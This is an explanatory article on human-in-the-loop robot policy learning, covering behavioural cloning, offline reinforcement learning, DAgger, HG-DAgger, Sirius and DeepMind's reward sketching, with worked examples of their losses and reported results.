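# Human-in-the-loop policy learning from demonstrations, stored data and human evaluation

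## How the loop works and what it asks of people

Human-in-the-loop policy learning is a way of teaching robots and simulated agents. People demonstrate a task, and a computer trains a control program on the recordings. People then watch the program at work, correct it and judge the result before the next training run. The approach draws on imitation learning, in which a machine copies recorded behaviour, and on reinforcement learning, in which it learns from a score for the outcome. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to write down as rules, such as folding a shirt or gripping a wet cup.

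Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, taught a two-armed robot to pack smartphones in this way. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moves two hand controllers, and the robot's arms follow. After several sessions, the researchers train a large neural network on the recordings, which can happen overnight with the robot switched off. Then the network drives the arms while the operator watches. If the robot is about to drop or damage the phone, the operator takes control, and the attempt up to that moment counts as a failure. If the robot merely gets stuck or runs out of time, the operator resets the scene to the point of failure and shows how to finish from there. All attempts, good and bad, go into the same store. Once the store has gained a fixed number of successes (50 for the phone task), the researchers retrain the network and repeat the process. The operator steps in often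 at first and less as the robot improves.

### Demonstrations, rewards and advantages

Training produces a policy, a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Given a camera image of the gripper hovering two centimetres to the left of the phone, a good packing policy outputs a small movement to the right. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, usually by steering the agent's own body, as the operator with the headset does. A rollout is one recorded attempt by the current policy, such as the robot's fourteenth try at the phone, with every image and motor command. In a takeover, a person seizes control during a rollout, and the actions they then supply are a correction. A round is one pass through collecting, training and judging.

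The simplest way to get from recordings to a policy is behavioural cloning, which trains the network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the quantity to minimise as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $h$ what the robot has observed so far, $g$ the task and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The quantity is small when the network gives a high probability to whatever the person did. Two weaknesses follow. Small mistakes take an imitator into situations absent from its data, where it makes larger ones (compounding error). And the formula contains no notion of a good or a bad action, so the network copies a fumble as faithfully as the recovery from it.

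Reinforcement learning adds that notion through the reward, a number attached to each step. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that fits almost any task: each step has a reward of −1, except that the last step has a reward of 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large negative reward if it fails. A person only has to supply a success label, which records whether the attempt achieved the task. A value function then predicts the total future reward from a given situation. If the robot is holding the phone and attempts from there usually take 40 more steps, the value is about −40.

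The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turns out than the value function predicted. Suppose the robot takes one step from the −40 position and reaches a point with 30 steps to go. The advantage is −1 − 30 + 40 = +9. If it fumbles instead and needs 60 more steps, the advantage is −1 − 60 + 40 = −21. An algorithm can use these numbers to pick out the useful moments of a mediocre attempt, which it cannot do with a single success label for the whole attempt.

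### Why train on stored data

Textbook reinforcement learning alternates between acting and learning, often over a very large number of attempts. Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, drops the acting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as finding the best possible policy using only a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that came next. The loop with the phone is a hybrid. Its store of data stays fixed while the network trains, and new data is added between rounds, which the older literature calls "growing batch".

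One reason to work this way is that every physical attempt wears the machine, takes time and usually needs a person to supervise and reset the scene. Half-trained policies are also dangerous, and a failure may break something. The other reason is that recordings can be reused. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It might then need no new recordings to make a soup with onions and carrots.

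In QT-Opt, a grasping project that Gao and colleagues describe, seven robot arms collected more than 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot-hours. Training on this stored data gave a success rate of 87% on unfamiliar objects. Fine-tuning on another 28,000 grasps, made with the current policy, raised it to 96%. The added data was about a twentieth the size of the original store but removed about two thirds of the remaining failures, which is a decent argument for collecting data in rounds rather than in one enormous session.

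### The action nobody tried

To choose between actions, an algorithm needs a value for each one, which is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The central difficulty of offline learning is that the value function can overrate actions that never appear in the data, and the algorithm can't try those actions to correct the error.

Suppose the gripper is holding the phone above the open box, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The robot can lower the phone slowly or let go. The store has 100 recordings from this position, and all of them show slow lowering because operators avoid dropping phones. Eighty succeeded, so the network learns a value of 0.80 for lowering. It has no data on letting go, but a neural network returns a number for any input. Here that number is 0.95, perhaps because the network extrapolates from scenes in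 which the robot dropped socks into a basket. A policy that takes the action with the higher value therefore lets go, which actually succeeds in only 10% of attempts, compared with 80% for plain imitation.

The error also spreads to earlier steps. One step earlier, the robot could either carry the phone straight to the box or set it down and regrip it. Regripping leads to success 85% of the time in the stored data, while the true value of carrying is 0.80. But the algorithm computes the value of carrying from the best action available afterwards, which gives max(0.80, 0.95) = 0.95. The policy therefore wrongly prefers carrying, even though the recordings covered both options properly at this step.

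An agent that could act would drop a few phones, and its estimate would fall towards 0.10. Offline, the agent can't test its estimate of 0.95, so nothing corrects it. The estimate can even rise. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that neural networks are smooth, so raising the values of neighbouring actions can also raise the overestimated value, which then feeds into the next update.

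This can happen even when the network is unbiased, because choosing the action with the highest prediction favors actions the network overestimates. Suppose letting go works 70% of the time, and the network's prediction is equally likely to be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Lowering the phone works 80% of the time, and the network predicts this correctly. When the prediction for letting go is 90%, the policy lets go and succeeds 70% of the time. When it is 50%, the policy lowers the phone and succeeds 80% of the time. The predicted success rate of the chosen action therefore averages 85%, while the actual rate averages 75%.

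Levine and colleagues show the effect in a simulated running task, where a standard algorithm trained only on stored data first improves and then gets sharply worse the longer it trains. More data does not generally prevent this, so it is not ordinary overfitting. More varied data does help. When the recorded behaviour is uniformly random, no actions are missing and ordinary algorithms can do very well. Human demonstrations are about as far from random as data can be, and the more skilled the demonstrators, the less the data contains about what happens after a wrong action. The failed rollouts in the phone-packing loop are valuable because they supply that information.

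Takeovers cause a subtler version of the problem. If operators always rescue a slipping phone, the recorded outcomes after a slip look fine, and a value function fitted to those outcomes will rate slipping too highly for a robot working alone. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by marking the attempt as failed at the moment of takeover. They also compute values from the action the current policy would take next, instead of from what the people and old policies in the stored data did next. On laundry folding, their full method succeeded in 58.7% of trials, compared with 45.0% for a version that used the recorded outcomes and ignored the individual action. With 60 trials per policy and a margin of about six points on each figure, the difference is only suggestive, though their method also did better on the other tasks.

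### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stay close to the data. The algorithm maximises value subject to a limit on how far the new policy may differ from the recorded behaviour, which rules out letting go of the phone because that never happens in the recordings. However, a policy tied to mediocre recordings tends to stay mediocre. Levine and colleagues therefore see more promise in a looser rule that excludes only actions outside the recorded range and leaves the policy free to concentrate on the best ones inside it. A related method is pessimism, which means training several value networks and using the lowest estimate. If two networks score letting go at 0.95 and 0.40, the action counts as 0.40 and loses to one scored at 0.80. Yang and colleagues used two networks by default and found that four did better on unfamiliar objects. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*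 (2026) proposes updating values only from actions whose estimates are fairly certain.

Another option is to give good data more weight. The network still imitates, but each recorded action is weighted in proportion to $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors better actions. With $\beta = 10$, the useful step from the earlier example (+9) gets a weight of about 2.5 and the fumble (−21) about 0.12, a ratio of about twenty to one. Training directly raises the probability of recorded actions only, so it does not directly encourage the untried action.

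Conditioning on quality keeps bad data in training, whereas weighting comes close to discarding it. Amin and colleagues attach a short text label to each recorded action, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and train the network to imitate every action given its label. At run time they always supply the positive label. *HIL-UMI* (2026) applies binary labels of this kind to recordings that people make with a handheld gripper in place of a robot arm, and collects new recordings in situations that the current policy's output suggests are unfamiliar.

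None of this creates evidence. If the stored data include no successful insertion of a cup into a holder, a person has to demonstrate one because, as Gao and colleagues note, more failed attempts may never reveal the right movement.

### Four jobs for people

In the dissertation *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which tested its methods largely on simulated drones, Goecks (2020) distinguishes three ways a person can help a machine learn: demonstrating, intervening and evaluating. A fourth job comes after training, when someone has to decide whether the policy may be used. One person often does several of these jobs, but they require different abilities and go wrong in different ways.

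The demonstrator supplies actions to copy and is usually assumed to be competent at the task. This is the most demanding role, because the person has to repeat the task until the recordings cover enough situations, and it is impossible for someone who cannot do the task. The demonstrator also has to be competent with the equipment, since someone who packs phones deftly by hand may be clumsy when using a headset and a pair of controllers. Several competent people can still produce a bad data set if they do the task in different ways. If half of them pick up a cup by the handle and half by the rim, a network that averages the two reaches for a spot that is neither handle nor rim.

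The corrector watches a rollout and takes over when it goes wrong. This assumes that the corrector takes over in time and then acts well. Amin and colleagues build the second assumption into their training by giving every human correction the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but later in the paper they concede that even expert operators "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". Some takeovers are meant only to prevent damage. An operator who pulls the arm back to save a glass is not showing how to finish the task, and if the recording doesn't mark the difference, the policy learns the retreat as part of the task.

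The person who judges behaviour during training gives success labels, scores or preferences between two attempts. Researchers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it can score far more behaviour than a person could watch. Judging takes less skill than the other roles. Goecks gives the example of an arm with many joints in a cramped space, which a person may be unable to steer but can easily see succeed or fail. Judges do need to be consistent, and people's standards change as the policy does. A grasp that was praised in the first week, when the robot was clumsy, may look poor in the fourth. If the machine acts faster than the person reacts, the judgement can also be applied to the wrong action. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) lists inconsistency and mistakes among the persistent problems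 of human teachers, who must also keep adapting as the learner changes.

The person who decides whether a policy is ready for use must be well informed, which is difficult because appearances can mislead. A gripper can close without grasping the object securely, and a cup can look clean when it isn't. An attempt that succeeded after a human took over was assisted, so the person judging it needs to know who was in control and when. Fewer takeovers may mean that the policy has improved or that the supervisor is paying less attention; Gao and colleagues warn against treating them as progress if failures rise at the same time. If the release decision relies on the same success labels that shaped the training, anything the labellers overlooked will go undetected at both stages.

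A policy that completes 60 trials without failure could still have a true failure rate of about 5%. At that rate, a robot packing a thousand phones a day would fail about fifty times a day.

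## Corrections while the learner acts: DAgger, HG-DAgger and Sirius

Suppose a policy steers a simulated car and has a 1% chance of leaving the road on each step. Its demonstrations came from good drivers who stayed on the road, so it has no examples of getting back, and once off it stays off. The chance that it is off the road at step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, which is 1% at the first step, 39% at the fiftieth and 63% at the hundredth. Adding up these chances gives the average time off the road in a 100-step drive:

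$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37 \text{ steps}.$$

If the car returned to the road right after each slip, the average would be 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

The gap widens on longer drives. Over 200 steps, the car spends 114 steps off the road without recovery and 2 with it. Without recovery, time off the road grows faster than the length of the drive, most clearly when slips are rare. With a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step, the car averages 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off the road.

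### Quadratic and linear bounds

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general version. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1 (in the driving example, 1 for every step off the road). Let $\pi^*$ be the expert, and suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. Then

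$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

This is the guarantee for behavioural cloning, which trains only on situations the expert encountered. On some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps, so a more careful proof could not remove the square from the bound. For the 100-step drive with a 0.1% error rate, the bound allows up to 10 extra steps off the road, and the car in the example spends about five.

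A better bound is available if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon .$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a road with a wide, firm shoulder, the expert can get the car back on the road in a step or two, so $u$ is 1 or 2, and an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 1 or 2 to the cost. On a cliff road, where no expert can undo the mistake, $u$ approaches $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Linear growth therefore requires a policy that rarely errs in the situations its own actions lead to, and a task in which mistakes are recoverable.

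### DAgger

Demonstrations alone can't supply the data for the better bound, because they show where the expert goes and not where the policy goes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues propose for collecting it:

1. The expert does the task, and a computer trains a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy does the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
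3. The computer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole store.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers keep the policy that does best in a final check.

The expert can also choose some of the actions in step 2. At each time step, the action comes from the expert with probability $\beta$ and from the policy otherwise, and $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. This stops the poor early policies from filling the stored data with situations that later policies never reach.

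After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies is guaranteed to meet the linear bound to within a constant. Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the best single policy for all the collected data, so the guarantee is weak if the policy is too simple to imitate the expert. The proof also requires unlimited attempts in each round and a strongly convex training loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Neural networks don't satisfy the second condition. With only a few attempts per round, the guarantee takes about $(uT)^2$ rounds. The analysis also assumes that the expert's answers are correct.

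Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The policy steered five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and a person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly identical and showed little about how to recover. SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from successive rounds, still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of one lap each. DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

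In *Super Mario Bros.* the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Behavioural cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get free, and more recordings of the same kind didn't help. Under DAgger, the learner ran into obstacles, received labels for those situations and learned to get free. The best version, which halved $\beta$ each round, covered 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Dropping $\beta$ to zero after the first round gave 2,980, and lowering it by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

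A third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter, produced a smaller gain. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training that assumed the previous letter was always correct. The smaller gain fits the theory, since a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so errors compound less.

### Why labelling every step is hard for people

A planning program can label every situation using some computing time, but the task is unnatural for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. When $\beta$ is zero, they lose this feedback because the steering wheel has no effect on the car. When $\beta$ is above zero, the driver controls the car on only some steps, which feels like lag in the steering. People compensate by steering harder, much as pilots can make an aircraft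 oscillate by overcorrecting. The labels then no longer show how the driver would normally drive.

Labelling afterwards avoids the lag but creates other problems. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier project in which people labelled slowed-down video after each drone flight. Labellers find it hard to show whether they mean a slight course correction or a sharp turn, and they never control the drone, so the method can't guarantee safety. They also spend much of their effort on situations that a competent policy would never reach.

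### HG-DAgger: letting the person take the wheel

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until a human supervisor judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The supervisor then takes full, uninterrupted control, steers back to safety, and returns control to the policy. HG-DAgger stores only the actions from these corrections, alongside the original demonstrations. Because the supervisor feels the car respond while correcting it, the labels should be as good as in an ordinary demonstration.

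Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane, one-way road where the policy had to weave around a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. Every method started with the same 10,000 demonstrated steps and added about 2,000 human-labelled steps in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger and behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when $\beta$ was lowest and the human driver had the least control. Kelly and colleagues hypothesise that the apparent steering lag had spoiled the labels.

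They also trained policies on a real car, with the obstacles and the road simulated and a safety driver on board. Over 5,000 recorded steps, behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also closer to the human driver's, by 21% on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. But the 5,000 steps covered only about a kilometre of road, which is too little to rank DAgger and HG-DAgger reliably. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further tests.

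HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to set a threshold for the policy's uncertainty. The policy consists of several networks, and the amount they disagree measures its uncertainty. HG-DAgger records this value at each takeover and averages the final quarter of the recorded values to get the threshold. In simulation, drives that began above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that began below it, and left the road 20 times as often. A signal like this could let a robot request help by itself, so the supervisor wouldn't have to watch constantly. HG-DAgger still requires constant watching, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using the method wherever a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

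### Demonstrations first, then takeovers

People with limited time have to choose between demonstrating more and supervising more. Goecks and colleagues compared these options by asking four people to teach a simulated drone to land on a small pad on top of a vehicle. The drone had four continuous controls, and a landing counted as a success if it was within half a metre of the pad's centre. Each person taught the drone from scratch in three ways: with demonstrations only, with takeovers only, and with demonstrations for the first half of the episodes and takeovers for the second. The policy updated during teaching, so a correction could affect the drone's behaviour almost at once.

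With 20 episodes, policies trained on demonstrations and takeovers together succeeded in 90.25% of test landings, and those trained on demonstrations alone in 76.25%, with standard errors of 5.6 and 2.7 points. With eight episodes the rates were 74.75% and 54%, and with four there was little difference. Training on takeovers alone did worst overall, because the policy started out random and the supervisor had nothing to refine.

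The combination also needed less steering. Over 20 episodes it used about 1,575 human-controlled steps, 38% fewer than demonstrations alone, which cut the time at the controls from four minutes to roughly two and a half. But the comparison holds the number of episodes equal, and a supervisor has to watch the drone for a whole episode even when correcting it for a few seconds, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce the time someone must spend watching. Four participants are too few to show how much the benefit varies from person to person, but its direction agrees with the bounds, since corrections supply the situations that demonstrations lack.

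### Learning from the moments without a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did by itself. But a supervisor who watches the policy drive and doesn't intervene has also judged that the driving was good enough. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method based on this observation, called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL).

EIL trains a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The score works like a cost, so the policy picks the action with the lowest one. Each recorded step constrains the score, in some cases by comparing it with a threshold $B$ that the researchers set to 0:

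- While the person leaves the policy alone, the score of its actions should be at most $B$.
- In the last stretch before a takeover, the score should be above $B$.
- During a correction, the person's action should score lower than every alternative.

Training penalises each violation by its size. For a step just before a takeover, the penalty is $\max(0, B-Q)$. If the policy drifts towards a wall with a score of −0.5 and the person then takes over, the penalty is 0.5. Training raises the score of drifting, so another action may then look better. HG-DAgger has no such penalty. It teaches the policy how to recover, but a policy can imitate the person's recoveries perfectly and still constantly get into situations that require them.

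In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn by choosing among 64 short paths. They counted the steps each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions, and measured how jerkily the final policy steered.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
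| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Behavioural cloning steered smoothly but never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving in half as many steps as EIL, unlike in the simulations, where EIL learned fastest. But HG-DAgger's car weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to training data full of abrupt corrections, whereas EIL also learned from calm stretches of driving.

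They used a simulated expert to vary how readily the supervisor stepped in. An expert who intervened at the slightest flaw kept the policy out of the situations it could learn most from, while one who hardly ever intervened gave it few corrections or demonstrations. The expert's consistency also mattered. In a racing game, the expert was a neural network that often scored similar-looking situations very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

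### Sirius

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) combines the human-gated takeover with the attention to timing in Sirius, a system for robot arms that work while they are still learning. A person watches every attempt and takes over when one goes wrong, so that together the person and the robot complete the task every time. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded so far. Sirius aims to make the policy succeed more often without help and to reduce the person's workload.

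Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the 15 steps before each takeover, and everything else the policy did alone. Training is weighted behavioural cloning, which minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[w(c)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],\qquad w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the store and $P^*(c)$ the share it should have in training. Corrections always get half. The steps before a takeover get nothing, demonstrations keep their actual share, and the policy's other steps get the remainder. In a made-up store of 10,000 steps, this works out as follows.

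| Class | Steps in store | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 1 |
| Policy acting alone | 6,000 | 30% | 0.5 |
| 15 steps before a takeover | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 50% | 5 |

Each correction step therefore counts ten times as much as an ordinary policy step. Liu and colleagues reason that corrections take human effort and come from the situations the robot can't handle. HG-DAgger discards the policy's own successful steps, but they keep them because the extra data makes training more stable.

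These weights serve the same purpose as advantages in offline reinforcement learning but do not require a value function. This suits the data, because a person rescues every failing attempt, leaving no failures for a value function to learn from.

#### Tasks and results

Liu and colleagues chose four tasks that need precise contact. In simulation, the arm fitted a square nut over a column and, in a harder task, inserted a hook into a tiny hole and hung a wrench on it. A real arm pushed two gears onto their shafts and, in a separate task, packed a coffee pod into a drawer. The operator steered with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves and tilts in every direction. Each task began with 30 to 80 demonstrations and went through three rounds. A round ended when the new corrections amounted to a third of the original demonstration data, so by the end the person had supplied as much correction data as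 demonstration data.

The comparison methods were behavioural cloning, an offline reinforcement learning method called Implicit Q-Learning, and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), the closest predecessor. IWR also devotes half of the training to corrections, but it treats all other data alike, so it keeps the mistakes before a takeover and the demonstrations lose influence. Implicit Q-Learning received a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for steps under human control and −0.25 for the steps before a takeover, so it had access to the same information about interventions as Sirius.

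After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier methods of 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The simulation results come from three training runs, with 100 trials per saved policy. On the real arm, the researchers trained each method once, picked the most promising of five saved policies and tested it 32 times. At a success rate of 75%, 32 trials give a standard error of about eight points, so the 27% figure is less certain than the 8% figure.

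The researchers also tested the weights on the simulated tasks, using data from the first round. Success fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class, or when corrections made up much more or much less than half of the training. Too small a share makes little use of the corrections, while too large a share leaves the policy with less of the variety in the other data.

The share of steps under human control fell from round to round, and fell further than under IWR. On the nut task, takeovers became rarer and shorter. The operator intervened often during ten consecutive gear insertions at the start, but hardly at all during another ten after the third round. Liu and colleagues use the share of steps under human control as their measure of workload, which leaves out the effort of watching. The operator still had to watch every attempt from beginning to end and may have been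 just as tired.

#### What to forget

A robot that works every day soon records more attempts than it can usefully train on. By the third round, the nut task had produced over 3,000 attempts and the hook task over 1,600. Liu and colleagues capped the store at 500 attempts and compared five rules for which to delete: the oldest, the newest, random ones, those with the most takeovers, and those with the fewest.

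Only the last rule did as well as keeping everything, and in places it did better. It also halved the training needed to reach a 90% success rate. The rule keeps the attempts that went badly, which contain the most corrections and the most unusual situations. An attempt that the robot completes without help mostly repeats what is already in the store. However, if one supervisor intervenes far more than the others, that person's habits will gradually dominate the store. The experiment could not reveal this risk because it had only one operator.

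#### Twelve supervisors instead of one

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, show how large such differences are. They asked 12 students to teach the simulated nut task. After about ten minutes of practice, each student gave 50 demonstrations and supervised 150 attempts. Policies trained on one person's demonstrations alone succeeded between 14.0% and 42.9% of the time. Adding that person's supervised attempts raised the range to 44.8–72.7%, so even the lowest success rate was above the highest from demonstrations alone. This is encouraging for takeovers, although these policies were also trained on four times as many recorded attempts.

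The students supervised very differently. One controlled the arm for 19% of the steps and another for 57%. They averaged between 1.8 and 5.2 takeovers per attempt, and their takeovers lasted between 7 and 24 steps on average. Sirius still beat IWR and behavioural cloning on the combined data. But a policy trained on data from the most effective students did better than one trained on the same amount of data from all 12, so the greater variety of supervision did not make up for its lower quality.

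### Does a takeover mean that the robot was doing badly?

Sirius assumes that the 15 steps before a takeover were bad and that the steps before those were fine. The weight test gives this some support, since policies did worse when training gave those 15 steps the same weight as other steps. Discarding them helped on average for that operator and those tasks, but it could have done so even if many of the discarded steps were good.

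The number 15 comes from one operator, who took about two seconds to react while the robot made 7.5 movements a second. Other people can be much slower. A participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) let a robot sit against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds in case it freed itself, and people in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) often waited until the end of the task. If an operator waited 20 seconds at Sirius's pace, the robot would make 150 movements while stuck, and Sirius would discard the last 15 and keep the other 135 as behaviour to copy.

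A supervisor who intervenes too readily causes the opposite error. If the operator takes over whenever a gear comes near its shaft, Sirius discards the preceding two seconds each time, even though the policy was approaching correctly. When this happens at the same point in most attempts, the stored data will contain few examples of the policy's own approach to the shaft, and the policy will have to learn that part of the task mainly from the demonstrations.

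Even perfectly timed interventions would not always isolate the mistake, because it may have happened much earlier. Suppose the gripper picks up a gear at a slight tilt, carries it for five seconds and jams it on the shaft, and the operator then steps in. Sirius discards the jamming but keeps the tilted grasp, which happened nearly 40 steps earlier. An accurate value function could be used to trace the failure back to the grasp, but training it would require recorded failures.

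Discarding a step is also milder than discouraging it. With a weight of zero, the policy doesn't learn to copy the step, and it learns what to do instead only from corrections and demonstrations in similar situations. EIL trains the policy to avoid the steps before a takeover, which should work better when those steps are labelled correctly and do more harm when they aren't. Zero weight is therefore probably safer when supervisors' timing is unpredictable. Sirius may be more vulnerable to poor corrections than to mistimed takeovers, because it gives even hesitant or clumsy corrections the highest weight in the stored data.

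*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses the timing of interventions without relying on a fixed window. It builds a model of how people come to intervene and trains the policy through that model, using both the moments with a takeover and the moments without one. The method learned a policy from only a handful of takeovers.

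## Drawing rewards on stored video: DeepMind's robot arm, 2019

In *A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) kept every failure and asked people how well the robot was doing at each moment. Sirius, which came later, learns what people think of the robot's behaviour only from when they take over, and it has no failures from which to train a value function. The DeepMind loop combined demonstrations, purely offline training and human judgement six years before Amin and colleagues did the same with a much larger network. The work later appeared at a robotics conference as *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*.

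A single arm with a two-fingered gripper worked over a basket 35 cm square, choosing a movement ten times a second. It had three tasks: lifting a green object, stacking a green object on a red one, and lifting a cloth. The loop has seven steps:

1. An operator demonstrates the task, steering the arm with a six-way mouse or a virtual-reality controller.
2. A database called NeverEnding Storage saves everything the arm does, whatever the purpose and however badly it goes.
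3. People draw reward curves over some of the stored videos.
4. A computer trains a reward model on the curves and uses it to score all the recordings.
5. The computer trains several policies on the scored recordings while the arm does nothing.
6. The arm runs the most promising policies, and the new recordings go into the store.
7. Occasionally, the researchers test one policy under controlled conditions.

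The store held about 400 hours of recordings. Roughly half, 191 hours in 36,500 episodes, came from work with cloth. People steered the arm for only about 16 of those hours. Another 32 hours came from a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times, sometimes picking something up by accident.

Operators could also take over from a running policy, and most of the human-steered episodes were takeovers. Unlike in Sirius, corrections had no special weight in training. A correction's value depended on the reward it led to, so a clumsy one should do less harm.

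### A curve over a video

In the third step, reward sketching, an annotator moves a cursor through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot is to finishing the task. For stacking, the curve might rise to 0.4 as the gripper closes on the green block, fall to 0.1 when the block slips out, and rise again on the second try. The annotator draws in the green band at the top of the scale only when the task is done. Visitors to the project page, *data driven robotics*, can draw a curve and compare it with the reward model's prediction.

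One annotator can score hundreds of frames a minute this way. The average cloth episode lasts 19 seconds, or about 190 steps. A sketch provides a reward for each step, whereas a success label provides one judgment for the whole episode. Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting, 1,201 for stacking and 585 for the cloth, or 1.6% of the cloth recordings. They chose demonstrations of the target task as good examples and episodes from other tasks as bad ones.

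Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but often used different scales. One might rate a firm grasp 0.3 and a block held over its target 0.6, while another might rate them 0.5 and 0.8. A network trained to reproduce these numbers would have to predict values in between. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly to reproduce the order of moments within an episode.

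### The two losses

Let $s(x)$ be the height of the sketch at frame $x$ and $r(x)$ the reward that the model predicts. Training uses two hinge losses, which are penalties that stay at zero as long as a condition holds by some margin and otherwise grow in a straight line. The first compares two frames of the same episode. If the sketch puts frame $q$ more than 0.2 above frame $t$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\; r(x_t)-r(x_q)+0.1\}.$$

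The prediction for $q$ must therefore exceed the prediction for $t$ by at least 0.1. The second loss concerns single frames and fixes the meaning of success:

$$L_{\text{success}}=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;0.9-r(x)\} & \text{if } s(x)>0.85,\\ \max\{0,\;r(x)-0.7\} & \text{if } s(x)<0.85.\end{cases}$$

The total is $L_{\text{rank}}+10\,L_{\text{success}}$. Suppose a half-trained model makes these predictions for a stacking video:

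| Moment | Sketch | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes on the green block | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Green block hovers over the red one | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Green block rests on the red one | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The sketch puts hovering 0.30 above grasping, so the ranking loss applies. The model ranks them the other way round, which gives a penalty of 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.15. The other two pairs are in the right order and far enough apart to add no penalty. The finished stack scores 0.10 below its minimum of 0.9, and the factor of ten raises that penalty to 1.0. Training will therefore mainly improve the model's recognition of the finished stack, and to a lesser extent its ordering of the earlier moments.

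An annotator who had drawn the first two moments at 0.30 and 0.60 would have produced the same penalties. But scale matters a little. If the two moments had been drawn at 0.50 and 0.65, the gap between them would have been below the 0.2 threshold, and the pair would have dropped out of training.

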